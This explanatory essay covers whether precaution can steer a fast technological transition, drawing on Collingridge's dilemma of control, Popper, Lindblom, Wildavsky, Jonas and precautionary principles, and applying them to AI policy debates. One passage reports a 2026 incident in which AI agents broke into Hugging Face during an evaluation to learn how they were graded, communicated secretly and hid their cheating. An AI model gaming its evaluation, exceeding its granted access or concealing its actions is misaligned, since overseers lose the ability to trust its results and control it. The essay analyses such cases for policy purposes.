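# Can deliberate precaution steer a rapid technological transition despite limited human foresight?

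## What the question asks and why timing makes it hard

A technological transition is a period in which a new technology changes the economy, institutions or the balance of power. The spread of the car was one, and artificial intelligence (AI) may be bringing about another, faster one. Governments, companies and scholars have long disagreed about how far anyone can deliberately direct such a change. Much of this disagreement concerns precaution, which means acting to prevent a serious harm before there is proof that it will occur. But legislators and administrators often want evidence of harm before they will act, as Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*. Precaution depends on foresight, which means beliefs about future events, or about the range of possible ones, that are good enough to act on.

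Steering a technology can mean changing whether it arrives, when it arrives, what form it takes, or the order in which it and related changes arrive. Arguments about steering often confuse these, and the car shows why they should be kept separate. According to Flink's *Car Culture*, Americans commonly believed by 1903 that the automobile would soon replace the horse. A government that tried to prevent this would probably have failed. The car's form was less settled, because steam, electric and petrol engines were still competing to power it at the end of the nineteenth century. *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* examines the "lock-in" hypothesis, which holds that some minor difference in conditions around 1900 might have put a different engine into most of today's vehicles. A country could also choose whether to seal its roads before or after it let fast cars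 onto them. Even proof that nobody could have kept the car off the roads would therefore not show that its date, form and order were fixed.

Some people doubt that societies have even this much influence. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, most academic specialists hold that societies shape their technologies, yet nearly every influential American who speaks about AI describes it as in some basic way out of control.

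### Limited minds and unknown outcomes

In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, a Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) listed what the classical theory of choice demands: knowledge of every alternative, knowledge of the consequences of each, settled views about the value of those consequences, and a single scale on which to compare them. Nobody meets these demands, including anyone who tries to steer a technological transition. Simon used the term bounded rationality for decisions made with limited knowledge, attention and computing power. For example, people selling a house cannot know every buyer who might turn up, or work out exactly what another week of waiting is worth, so they settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing, and noted that the acceptable level tends to rise when good offers are plentiful and fall when they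 are scarce.

Even when a question has a definite answer, finding it can be impractical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi, even though calculating that digit might cost more than the prize.

Limits of this kind affect how people frame a problem as well as how they solve it. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon studied two officials who jointly ran the city's playgrounds. They agreed on the programme's aims but quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. The head of public works saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the head of recreation saw it as a place where children played with adult help. Neither had any measure of what an extra dollar would achieve in maintenance or supervision. People who agree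 that a new technology should be "safe" or "beneficial" may well be in the same position.

Decision-makers also differ in how much they know about what may happen. Under risk, they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances, for an average gain of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the average gain falls to zero, which a person can calculate before betting. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities. The buyer of a used car knows that the gearbox may last for years or fail next month, but has no good estimate of how likely either is. Under ignorance, they don't know all the possible outcomes. When the iPhone launched, people could guess at many of its social effects but not quantify them, and *Experimental Technology & The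 Principles of Engineering Ethics* points out that other effects were completely unknown.

Some decision theorists would dispute the distinction between risk and uncertainty, because a person can always name the odds at which they would bet. Ignorance is harder to treat this way, because assigning some probability to "something else" gives a forecaster little guidance on what to do about it.

Ignorance matters more when people cannot reverse what they have done. A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take far more money or effort than not taking it would have. An owner can repaint a house that was painted the wrong colour, but cannot get back a medieval house after demolishing it.

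### The dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the dilemma of control, which holds that a technology is easy to change before its effects are known and hard to change afterwards. His original wording, quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), makes two separate claims, one about knowledge and one about power. The first is that early on, when people could still control a technology, they cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. The second is that by the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

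The first claim is based on the reasoning that a technology's effects depend on much besides the invention. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that these effects become evident only after firms have widely sold products based on the technology and people have adjusted their behaviour around them. The second claim rests on entrenchment, the build-up of investment, habits and interests that makes a technology hard to change. Pearson, writing on path dependence, takes four sources of this lock-in from the economist Brian Arthur. Growing output lowers the cost of each unit (scale), makers and users become more skilled (learning), people come to expect that the technology will last and plan accordingly (adaptation), and each user benefits from others using it (network effects).

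Forecasts can add to the process. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, using the example of energy supply. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra capacity in case it does. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, and the forecast appears to have been right. By then the country depends more heavily on one kind of power station, and nobody has found out whether a different system would have served it better.

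The early car in Britain illustrates both claims. The country had 8,000 cars at the start of the twentieth century and 21 million by its end, according to the Tring Local History Museum's *Roads, and Those in Tring*. While cars were still few, dust was the chief cause of feeling against them, according to Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905). In Hansard (1908), the official record of Parliament, Lord Willoughby urged the government to enforce a limit of about ten miles an hour in villages, largely because of dust. He had also counted 215 deaths from motor traffic in newspaper reports for 1907.

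These harms were real, but they were a poor guide to what came later. Arie Haagen-Smit discovered only in the 1950s that car exhaust was producing photochemical smog in Los Angeles, so no peer in 1908 could have legislated against it. *Locked into the car* (2018), by ACOLA, which represents Australia's learned academies, adds congestion, sedentary lives and the land used for vehicle infrastructure to the later harms. Ball's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* adds retail parks at the edge of town.

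Resistance to control came early. There were about 60,000 cars on British roads when Lord Montagu, a keen motorist, said in the same debate that drastic legislation would hurt many workers and a large amount of capital. Willoughby complained that motorists had every social and financial influence behind them, and that the police could not enforce the existing 20 mph limit in open country. Roads, car parks and repair businesses then grew up around the car and made it even harder to displace.

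The British case doesn't fit the dilemma neatly. The car had powerful defenders some forty years before anyone knew about smog, so there may never have been a time when people both knew enough and had enough power to act. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. If the period when people have enough power overlaps with the period when they know enough, they can act on good evidence. Otherwise, they must either act on weak evidence or act late and accept the consequences.

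Collingridge saw some hope of managing the dilemma and proposed keeping decisions easy to correct. Later experience also counts against the dilemma's starkest form. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, often because a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, a new factory process may still burn fuel and emit gases that chemists understand. In civil aviation and nuclear power, knowledge of the rare disasters was poor, but control was strong because a few competent organisations ran the systems and almost everyone accepted the need for strict safeguards. Regulators had more trouble when the mechanism of harm was new, as with chlorofluorocarbons damaging the ozone layer. They also struggled when the harm depended on how people chose to use a technology, or when one loose name covered many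 different activities.

Even the successes often came late. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. The same article acknowledges that such a sequence counts as success only if nature does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

AI fits several of these descriptions at once. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that it mostly speeds up or alters activities that authorities already oversee, so some of its harms should be familiar. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists it among the technologies with one loose name and many uses. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that developers deploy it continuously in high-stakes sectors, where people may recognise the consequences only after significant harm. Slow legal institutions make the problem harder,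 according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026).

### Why speed matters

The harm from correcting a mistake slowly depends on how much the technology grows in the meantime. Collingridge judged how correctable a decision was partly by its response time, the time people need to discover and remedy a mistake, and partly by its control cost, the cost of applying the remedy. If the scale of a technology doubles every *D* years and people take *T* years to notice and correct a fault, the scale grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) before the correction takes hold.

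If responding to a problem takes three years, a technology that doubles every five years grows about 1.5-fold (2^0.6) in that time, while one that doubles every six months grows 64-fold (2^6). A fault that first appears in a thousand machines will have spread to about 1,500 in the slow case and 64,000 in the fast one before it is corrected.

| Doubling time | Growth during a three-year response | Growth during a one-year response |
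|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 2 years | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 64-fold | 4-fold |

Faster institutions help a great deal, as the last column shows. But they would have to notice and correct the fault in under four months to limit the fast technology to the slow one's 1.5-fold growth.

The car is an earlier example of a fast-spreading technology that legislators had to deal with. Montagu's figure of 60,000 cars in 1908, against 8,000 at the start of the century, implies a doubling roughly every two and three-quarter years. A Royal Commission reported on the car in July 1906, and two years later the government was still considering the question and proposing to renew the old Act. At that pace, the number of cars would have grown by about two thirds in those two years, whereas with a doubling time of six months it would have grown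 sixteenfold.

These sums illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real AI system. Few technologies could keep doubling every six months for long. Scale is also a rough proxy for harm, and a software company, unlike a carmaker, may be able to correct every copy of its product at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general relation as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), between the consequential capabilities of AI systems and the capacity to control them. The gap widens whenever capabilities grow faster than the capacity to control them. A widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, since that depends on what people permit the systems to do and on how well monitoring and intervention work.

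Noticing a technology's problems may take longer than correcting them. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI that acts through machines in the physical world, treats the time it takes for effects to become visible as a separate source of delay between deployment and institutional response. For smog, this delay alone lasted about half a century.

### Five views and what divides them

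*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) gives two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma: keep regulation flexible enough to adapt quickly, or predict as early as possible which futures a technology may bring. Regulation is harder to adapt in time when the technology grows fast, and ignorance makes early prediction difficult. There are five competing views on how to respond.

Supporters of trial and error argue that people learn what a technology does mainly by using it, so they should proceed in small steps that they can correct. Supporters of precaution reply that when the possible harm is grave enough, ignorance is itself a reason to hold back. Those who favour gradual adoption would take irreversible steps slowly, because evidence arrives in the meantime and keeping a choice open has value of its own. A fourth group would build institutions and agree on responses early, before change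 becomes too fast for anyone to correct. A fifth group regards delay itself as harmful, because people go without a technology's benefits while they wait, and that loss may exceed the harm that caution prevents.

These views depend partly on values, such as how to weigh a remote catastrophe against a likely benefit, and partly on four questions of fact. The first is how far ahead people have foreseen technological change. Early preparation requires at least a rough idea of the trouble to come, and the case for trial and error is strongest if nobody can have one. The second is whether planners can protect their plans from predictable human error, since a cautious plan full of such errors may be worse than none. The third is whether deliberate restraint has ever changed the course of a technology and, if so, whether it prevented the technology, delayed it or only changed its form. The fourth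 is whether competitors will hold back when each fears that the others will not. If they will not, a cautious country or company may change little except who develops the technology first. The attempt in 2026 to slow the development of AI offers a recent test of whether they will.

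## The case for trial and error over planning ahead

The case for trial and error starts from the claim that planning a technological transition requires knowledge nobody can have in advance. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, made the best-known argument for this claim in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as journal articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the rise of fascism and the Second World War prompted him to begin the work. Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that scholars can discover where history is heading, and he regarded Marxism as a leading example.

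### What Popper's argument rules out

Popper gave the argument its final form in the book's preface. It runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method lets people predict how their scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. It follows that there can be no theoretical science of history that yields predictions in the way physics does.
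5. Historicists are therefore pursuing an aim that nobody can achieve.

Few people would dispute the first step, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Popper defended it by arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future discoveries. A chemist who could deduce next year's result today would already have it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with an imagined Stone Age conversation in which someone predicts the invention of the wheel, but has to explain what a wheel is and so invents it.

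This reasoning applies only to people predicting their own discoveries. A company that keeps its results secret may know quite well what its rivals will find out next year. But nobody already knows what humanity as a whole has yet to discover.

Popper also argued that because history happens only once, nobody can test a supposed law of its development on new cases. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, reproduces a passage in which he compares the historicist to someone who studies a single caterpillar. However carefully they watch it, they will not foresee the butterfly. But a person who has seen other caterpillars turn into butterflies can foresee it easily. Much of the present dispute about AI concerns whether earlier technologies, such as electricity, are similar enough to AI to help predict how it will develop.

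The third step does not fully follow from the first two. If new knowledge strongly affects history without wholly determining it, events that depend little on new knowledge may still be predictable. Popper accepted this. The argument allows conditional predictions, such as an economist's prediction that a price ceiling will cause a shortage. It rules out historical forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge shapes the outcome.

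We therefore cannot predict particular discoveries, but we can still foresee many hazards. An engineer who doesn't know which battery chemistry will win over the next twenty years can still expect devices that store a lot of energy in a small space to catch fire sometimes. Broad directions may also be foreseeable. Some readers object on Marx's behalf that he described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. Mises Wire, a free-market publication, sets this objection aside to examine the argument itself. *Historical Laws* (1959), a critical review of Popper's book, makes the related complaint that he described historicism selectively enough to tie it to totalitarianism.

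Popper's argument is therefore a strong objection to detailed timetables for a technology, but a much weaker objection to guarding against a familiar type of harm or preparing for several possible futures without claiming to know which will come.

### Reform in small steps

If nobody can predict the course of history, a blueprint for a whole society rests largely on guesses. Popper called trying to carry out such a blueprint utopian social engineering, and recommended piecemeal social engineering instead. A piecemeal engineer may have great ambitions for society, but she changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what she expected, and adjusts. Popper thought people constantly run small social experiments like these, for example when a government introduces a new tax or a grocer opens a shop.

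Utopian experiments teach their organisers very little. When a government changes many things at once, nobody can tell which change produced which result. A government that has committed itself entirely to one plan also tends to silence people who complain about it, and so loses its best source of information about its mistakes. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) opens a chapter on piecemeal engineering with Popper's advice "to look out for our mistakes".

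A technology that alters work, schooling and warfare within a few years causes the same trouble as a dictator who changes everything at once, even though nobody planned the changes. A ministry that tries one small reform in those years will struggle to tell what the reform did.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials already proceed by small steps and are right to do so. Textbooks recommended what Lindblom called the root method, in which an official settles her values, lists every way of achieving them, and uses theory to work out the consequences of each. An official responsible for inflation cannot do this, for much the same reasons that Simon gave in his account of bounded rationality. She instead uses the branch method, comparing a few options that differ slightly from present policy, so she has to predict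 only the effects of those differences. She decides whether a given reduction in inflation is worth a given rise in unemployment when she compares the options, rather than ranking her values beforehand. If a step goes wrong, she can usually reverse it before it has done much damage.

Genus and Stirling also stress that, in Lindblom's account, the people a policy is likely to affect take part in making it. They press their own interests and adjust to one another, which prevents some of the worst mistakes of central planning. For example, parents would notice that a new road will cut their village off from its school, which a planner might overlook.

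Small steps can add up to a large change, though perhaps one that nobody would have chosen. Lindblom conceded that officials who consider only policies close to the present one may miss an excellent policy further away. In a reply published in 1964, the policy scholar Yehezkel Dror argued that muddling through works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and if both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. A rapid technological transition puts all three conditions in doubt, and once the problem has changed, the existing policy is no longer a good starting point for the next one.

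### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, another American political scientist, applied similar thinking to danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from unforeseen harms. A city that bans a flammable type of cladding is practising anticipation, while training firefighters and keeping spare water builds resilience, because both help however a fire starts.

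Wildavsky favored resilience partly because of cost. A society has to pay for anticipation one hazard at a time, and many of those hazards will never occur. Wealth, skill and spare capacity are useful even against hazards that nobody foresaw. Wildavsky also attacked the rule that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error, which he called "trial without error". People who followed it strictly could do almost nothing, because they learn what is dangerous largely by trying things. They would also have to live with existing dangers that a new technology might have reduced.

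But Wildavsky did not recommend resilience for every danger. The best strategy depended on how well people could predict a change and how much they knew about what to do in response:

| | People know little about what to do | People know a lot about what to do |
|---|---|---|
| The change is easy to predict | More resilience than anticipation | Anticipation |
| The change is hard to predict | Resilience | More resilience than anticipation |

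Planning ahead is clearly better only when people know both what the danger is and how to prevent it. A coastal town with good records of past storm surges and engineers who know how to build a sea wall should build the wall. If the town doesn't know where the water will come from, or whether the wall will hold, it may do better to spend more of the money on boats, shelters and insurance.

The table sorts dangers by what people know about them and leaves out how much damage they could do. An unpredictable hazard falls under resilience whether it would break a few windows or destroy a town. But resilience depends on enough people and resources surviving the initial damage to recover from it.

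### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge applied this way of thinking to the choice of technology. He had concluded from the dilemma of control that early evidence about a technology would usually be poor, so he looked for ways to decide well without good evidence. As Genus and Stirling explain, he drew on Lindblom and on Popper's fallibilism, which holds that human error is unavoidable. He argued that because any choice may be mistaken, decision-makers should consider what would happen if it were. They should prefer options whose mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime, and are quick and cheap to correct.

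In practice, trial and error means keeping several technologies available so that society doesn't depend on one, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, Collingridge advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice is wrong. The warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct are long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge examined tower blocks built from prefabricated parts, large irrigation schemes, the US space shuttle and nuclear power in these terms.

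Britain committed itself to five nuclear power stations of a new design years before it could learn from operating a full-size one. In 1965 the government chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor for its second generation of stations after running only a small prototype. Builders had started work on all five stations by the end of 1970, but none supplied electricity until 1976. Dungeness B, the first they started, took until 1983.

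Suppose a planner expects demand for ten units of electricity. She can build one large station for £1,000 million, or ten small ones for £120 million each, £1,200 million in total. If her forecast is right, the small stations cost £200 million more. But if demand reaches only five units, she can stop after five small stations, having spent £400 million less than the large station would have cost.

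| | Demand reaches ten units | Demand reaches five units |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building large | £1,000 million | £1,000 million |
| Cost of building small | £1,200 million | £600 million |
| Cheaper choice | Large, by £200 million | Small, by £400 million |

The worst mistake from building small costs half as much as the worst from building large, and she can see this without estimating any probabilities. Collingridge would have approved, because he thought planners mislead themselves when they turn ignorance into a set of probabilities. If she does estimate the probability *p* of low demand, she will find that small stations are cheaper on average when 400*p* > 200(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is more than one third. But flexibility can be too expensive. If each small station cost £200 million, building small would never be cheaper than building large in this example.

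Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge's remedy but find gaps in it. Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to help correct it, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could influence more powerful interests. In the nuclear example, a household that would have preferred insulation to a power station had no obvious way to affect the decision. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between taking small steps and addressing problems such as climate change, which require urgent, large-scale change. Small changes can add up to a transformation, which partly eases the tension.

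Collingridge himself recognised that people may fail to look for mistakes. Experts can become attached to a technology, and a few of them can dominate a field. He named this the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings shaped an exposure limit that proved wrong. Competition makes this worse when rivals all try to perfect the same technology instead of exploring alternatives. Trial and error therefore needs cheap trials and independent critics, and an industry does not automatically produce such critics.

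### Resilience to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the best-known version of this approach to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods may improve quickly, but the other two stages limit how fast AI affects society.

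Electricity is one of the main examples in the case for trial and error. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, nearly forty years passed before the benefits of electric power showed up clearly in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing electric machinery until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and trained people differently.

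Learning is also slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but the process took more than two decades because they could not safely put large numbers of unproven cars on the road.

The more slowly these effects arrive, the more time there is for correction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject choosing policies by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value. An insurer can count past car accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, or a precise model from which to calculate their probability. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers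 and more technical expertise in government.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) present the current version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. But they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society.

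The "missing quadrant" in their title is part of a chart whose axes are how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology itself. Others understand the bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They think the next question should be whether people can make drug testing faster and more efficient.

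Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI, but they also give people time to notice its harms. Removing a bottleneck shortens that time, so reformers would need to improve the detection of mistakes at least as quickly as they speed up adoption.

Kapoor and colleagues describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as an example of what resilience can achieve. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, the main response was to make computers harder to attack. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and issued fixes more efficiently. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful, with fifteen-year-olds bringing down leading websites, and that government action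 might have reduced the harm.

They propose similar measures for biological weapons. Even with AI's help, an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. These precautions would work whether or not the attacker had used AI. Wildavsky would probably have called them anticipation, since they prevent a danger that people have already identified, so the resilience programme for AI includes a good deal of planning ahead.

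Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal, and concludes that its risks justify extraordinary government action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives a political reason why such action appeals to people more than resilience does. A president can restrict a few companies with an order, and the burden falls on the firms that created the risk. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government is not very good at. But restrictions create a single point of failure, because they could stop working if one breakthrough made powerful models much cheaper to train.

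Resilience therefore requires more than leaving things alone. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, from the American research organisation RAND (2026), makes resilience the central goal of policy and contrasts it with the "wait-and-see" approach that governments have so far taken to AI. But if the political diagnosis is right, it is also a problem for supporters of resilience, because a government too disorganised to invest in recovery will not become resilient merely by declining to restrict anything.

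### When people cannot recover from the first mistake

The main objection is that trial and error works only if people survive their errors and have time to learn from them. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin made this objection to supporters of nuclear power. He argued that people can rely on trial and error only if they have good reason to expect small errors and can recognise and correct them at once. A reactor accident might be enormous, and radiation from a leak might harm people so slowly that the evidence would come too late. Wildavsky replied that people often cannot know how large an error will be until they have tried something, which is true but does not make the error smaller.

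Dividing a large step into small ones doesn't remove the danger if each small step could itself end in disaster. If each trial has a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable error, the chance of getting through 100 trials is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If people learn enough from each trial to cut the risk of the next by 5 per cent, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. But this works only if survivable mistakes teach people how to avoid fatal ones. If the fatal mistake is of a different kind, the chance remains 37 per cent, and a long run of successes may make people overconfident.

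Change may also come faster than people can correct their mistakes. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict limits. It expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to emerge capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. Institutions would then no longer set the pace of change.

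Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test this possibility by having leading AI agents carry out open-ended research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers conclude that AI cannot yet do such research, and argue that forecasts of self-improvement rely too heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check. This is useful evidence about the agents of 2026, but the AI Futures Project's forecast extends to about 2035, so one early failure cannot settle the disagreement.

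AI could also cause serious harm before most organisations have adopted it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can use it without first redesigning a factory or retraining a workforce. Adoption is not slow everywhere, either. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. Trial and error is poorly suited to a power grid, because so many other services depend on it.

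Defenders of trial and error reply that warning signs usually appear while the harm is still small. Their best recent evidence is a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) argues that this behaviour became widely known while such agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. Known methods of control would have prevented the incident, and the public reaction was fierce. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) argues more generally that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than either side expects.

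The incident shows that people can get a warning before a catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence that they will keep getting warnings. The agents communicated secretly and hid their cheating, as the Breakthrough Journal also reports. People found out partly because the agents were bad at hiding what they did, and more capable agents may be better at it. A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it, and *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* leaves open whether companies will change their behaviour.

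The same essay admits that the original framework gave too little weight to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, relied too heavily on companies taking basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. These are serious admissions, because trial and error depends on institutions correcting their mistakes in time. In response, the essay calls for urgent investment in controlling AI agents, clearer legal liability for AI companies and stronger defences against particular dangers.

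Supporters of trial and error could also be more selective about which trials they encourage. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although they acknowledge that these would make a superintelligence harder to control. (A superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.) They add that policymakers should be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. Open-weight releases only partly meet Collingridge's test. They allow more independent researchers to look for faults and prevent society from depending on a few companies, but nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it. A government can repeal a reporting rule that turns out badly, so weak evidence can be enough to justify introducing one. It has much more reason to ask for evidence of safety before a company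 releases a powerful open-weight model.

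## The case that ignorance is itself a reason for caution

A government that demands evidence of safety before an irreversible step puts the burden of ignorance on those who want to take it. Supporters of trial and error would demand such evidence only in special cases. Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, thought modern technology had made these cases common. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, contains the best-known philosophical argument for caution under ignorance.

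### Jonas on forecasts of catastrophe

In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), Jonas began by arguing that all earlier moral systems took the human condition as fixed and the reach of human action as narrow. Someone who lied or stole could usually see who would suffer, and the harm seldom spread far. People can now alter the climate and their own genes, and so affect people who will live centuries later. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019), Bertrand Guillaume emphasises Jonas's worry that the power to act has outgrown the ability to predict.

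Jonas concluded that people have a duty to act only in ways compatible with the survival of genuine human life. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his rule that nobody may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". When forecasts conflict and the stakes are this high, decision-makers should therefore give a forecast of catastrophe more weight than a forecast of benefit.

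Jonas gave several reasons for treating the two forecasts differently. Evolution works through small changes and can survive many failures, whereas engineers make large changes and may not survive a single failure. People who freely start a project may also be unable to stop it, much as Collingridge later argued. Jonas's moral reason was that people may gamble with their own future but have no right to gamble with everyone else's merely to improve it. He allowed an exception when the gamble is the only way to avert something worse. A country facing annihilation may risk its existence to resist an invader, but a secure country may not take the same risk to become richer.

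Under this exception, someone can accept Jonas's rule and still favour a risky technology if they believe that humanity already faces a deadly threat and that the technology could remove it.

Guillaume also contrasts Jonas's duty to preserve humanity with precaution in law. Regulators treat precautionary measures as provisional and adjust them as evidence arrives, but Jonas thought uncertainty about large-scale technology would never go away. Guillaume objects that Jonas based the duty on a metaphysics of life he never quite established, and that he left unclear how a democracy would put it into practice. Many people would accept the duty without the metaphysics. The practical problem is harder, because a government that heeds every forecast of catastrophe gives the most influence to whoever makes the most frightening one, so it needs some test of which forecasts deserve a response.

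### What precautionary principles require

Precautionary principles supply such a test. They entered German environmental policy in the 1970s, and Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) counted versions in at least fourteen international documents. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) describes their common structure as a "tripod": how serious the possible harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what people should then do. The two versions most quoted by scholars differ on all three.

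| | Rio Declaration (1992) | Wingspread statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Evidence threshold | Full scientific certainty is unnecessary | Some causes and effects may remain unproven |
| Remedy | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | People should take precautions, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |

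The Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference, rules out lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for inaction, but a government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much. The Wingspread statement, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin, calls for action and applies even to minor harms. Sunstein observes that its effect depends largely on what the people with the burden of proof must show. A manufacturer may be able to show that a pesticide doesn't kill bees at normal doses, but nobody can show that it will never harm anything.

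Sunstein regards weak versions like Rio's as truisms, but useful ones for rebutting people who demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. Weak versions also allow remedies much milder than a ban. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence legal controls.

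### Choosing by the worst case

Strong versions need a further argument, because they ask people to give up likely benefits on thin evidence. One comes from decision theory. Suppose a government must either adopt or restrict a new technology that will turn out to be either safe or dangerous. The numbers measure how good each result would be for society.

| | The technology is safe | The technology is dangerous |
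|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 100 | −1000 |
| Restrict | 10 | 5 |

If the government knows the probability *p* that the technology is dangerous, it can compare the average payoffs of adopting and restricting. Adopting has the higher average when 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* > 10(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, which simplifies to 90 > 1095*p*, or *p* below about 8 per cent. At 5 per cent, adopting is worth 45 on average and restricting 9.75.

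A government that doesn't know *p* cannot make this comparison. It could instead follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst result of adopting is −1000 and the worst result of restricting is 5, so the government restricts. It would do so even if the true chance of harm were one in a billion, or if a safe technology were worth a million instead of 100.

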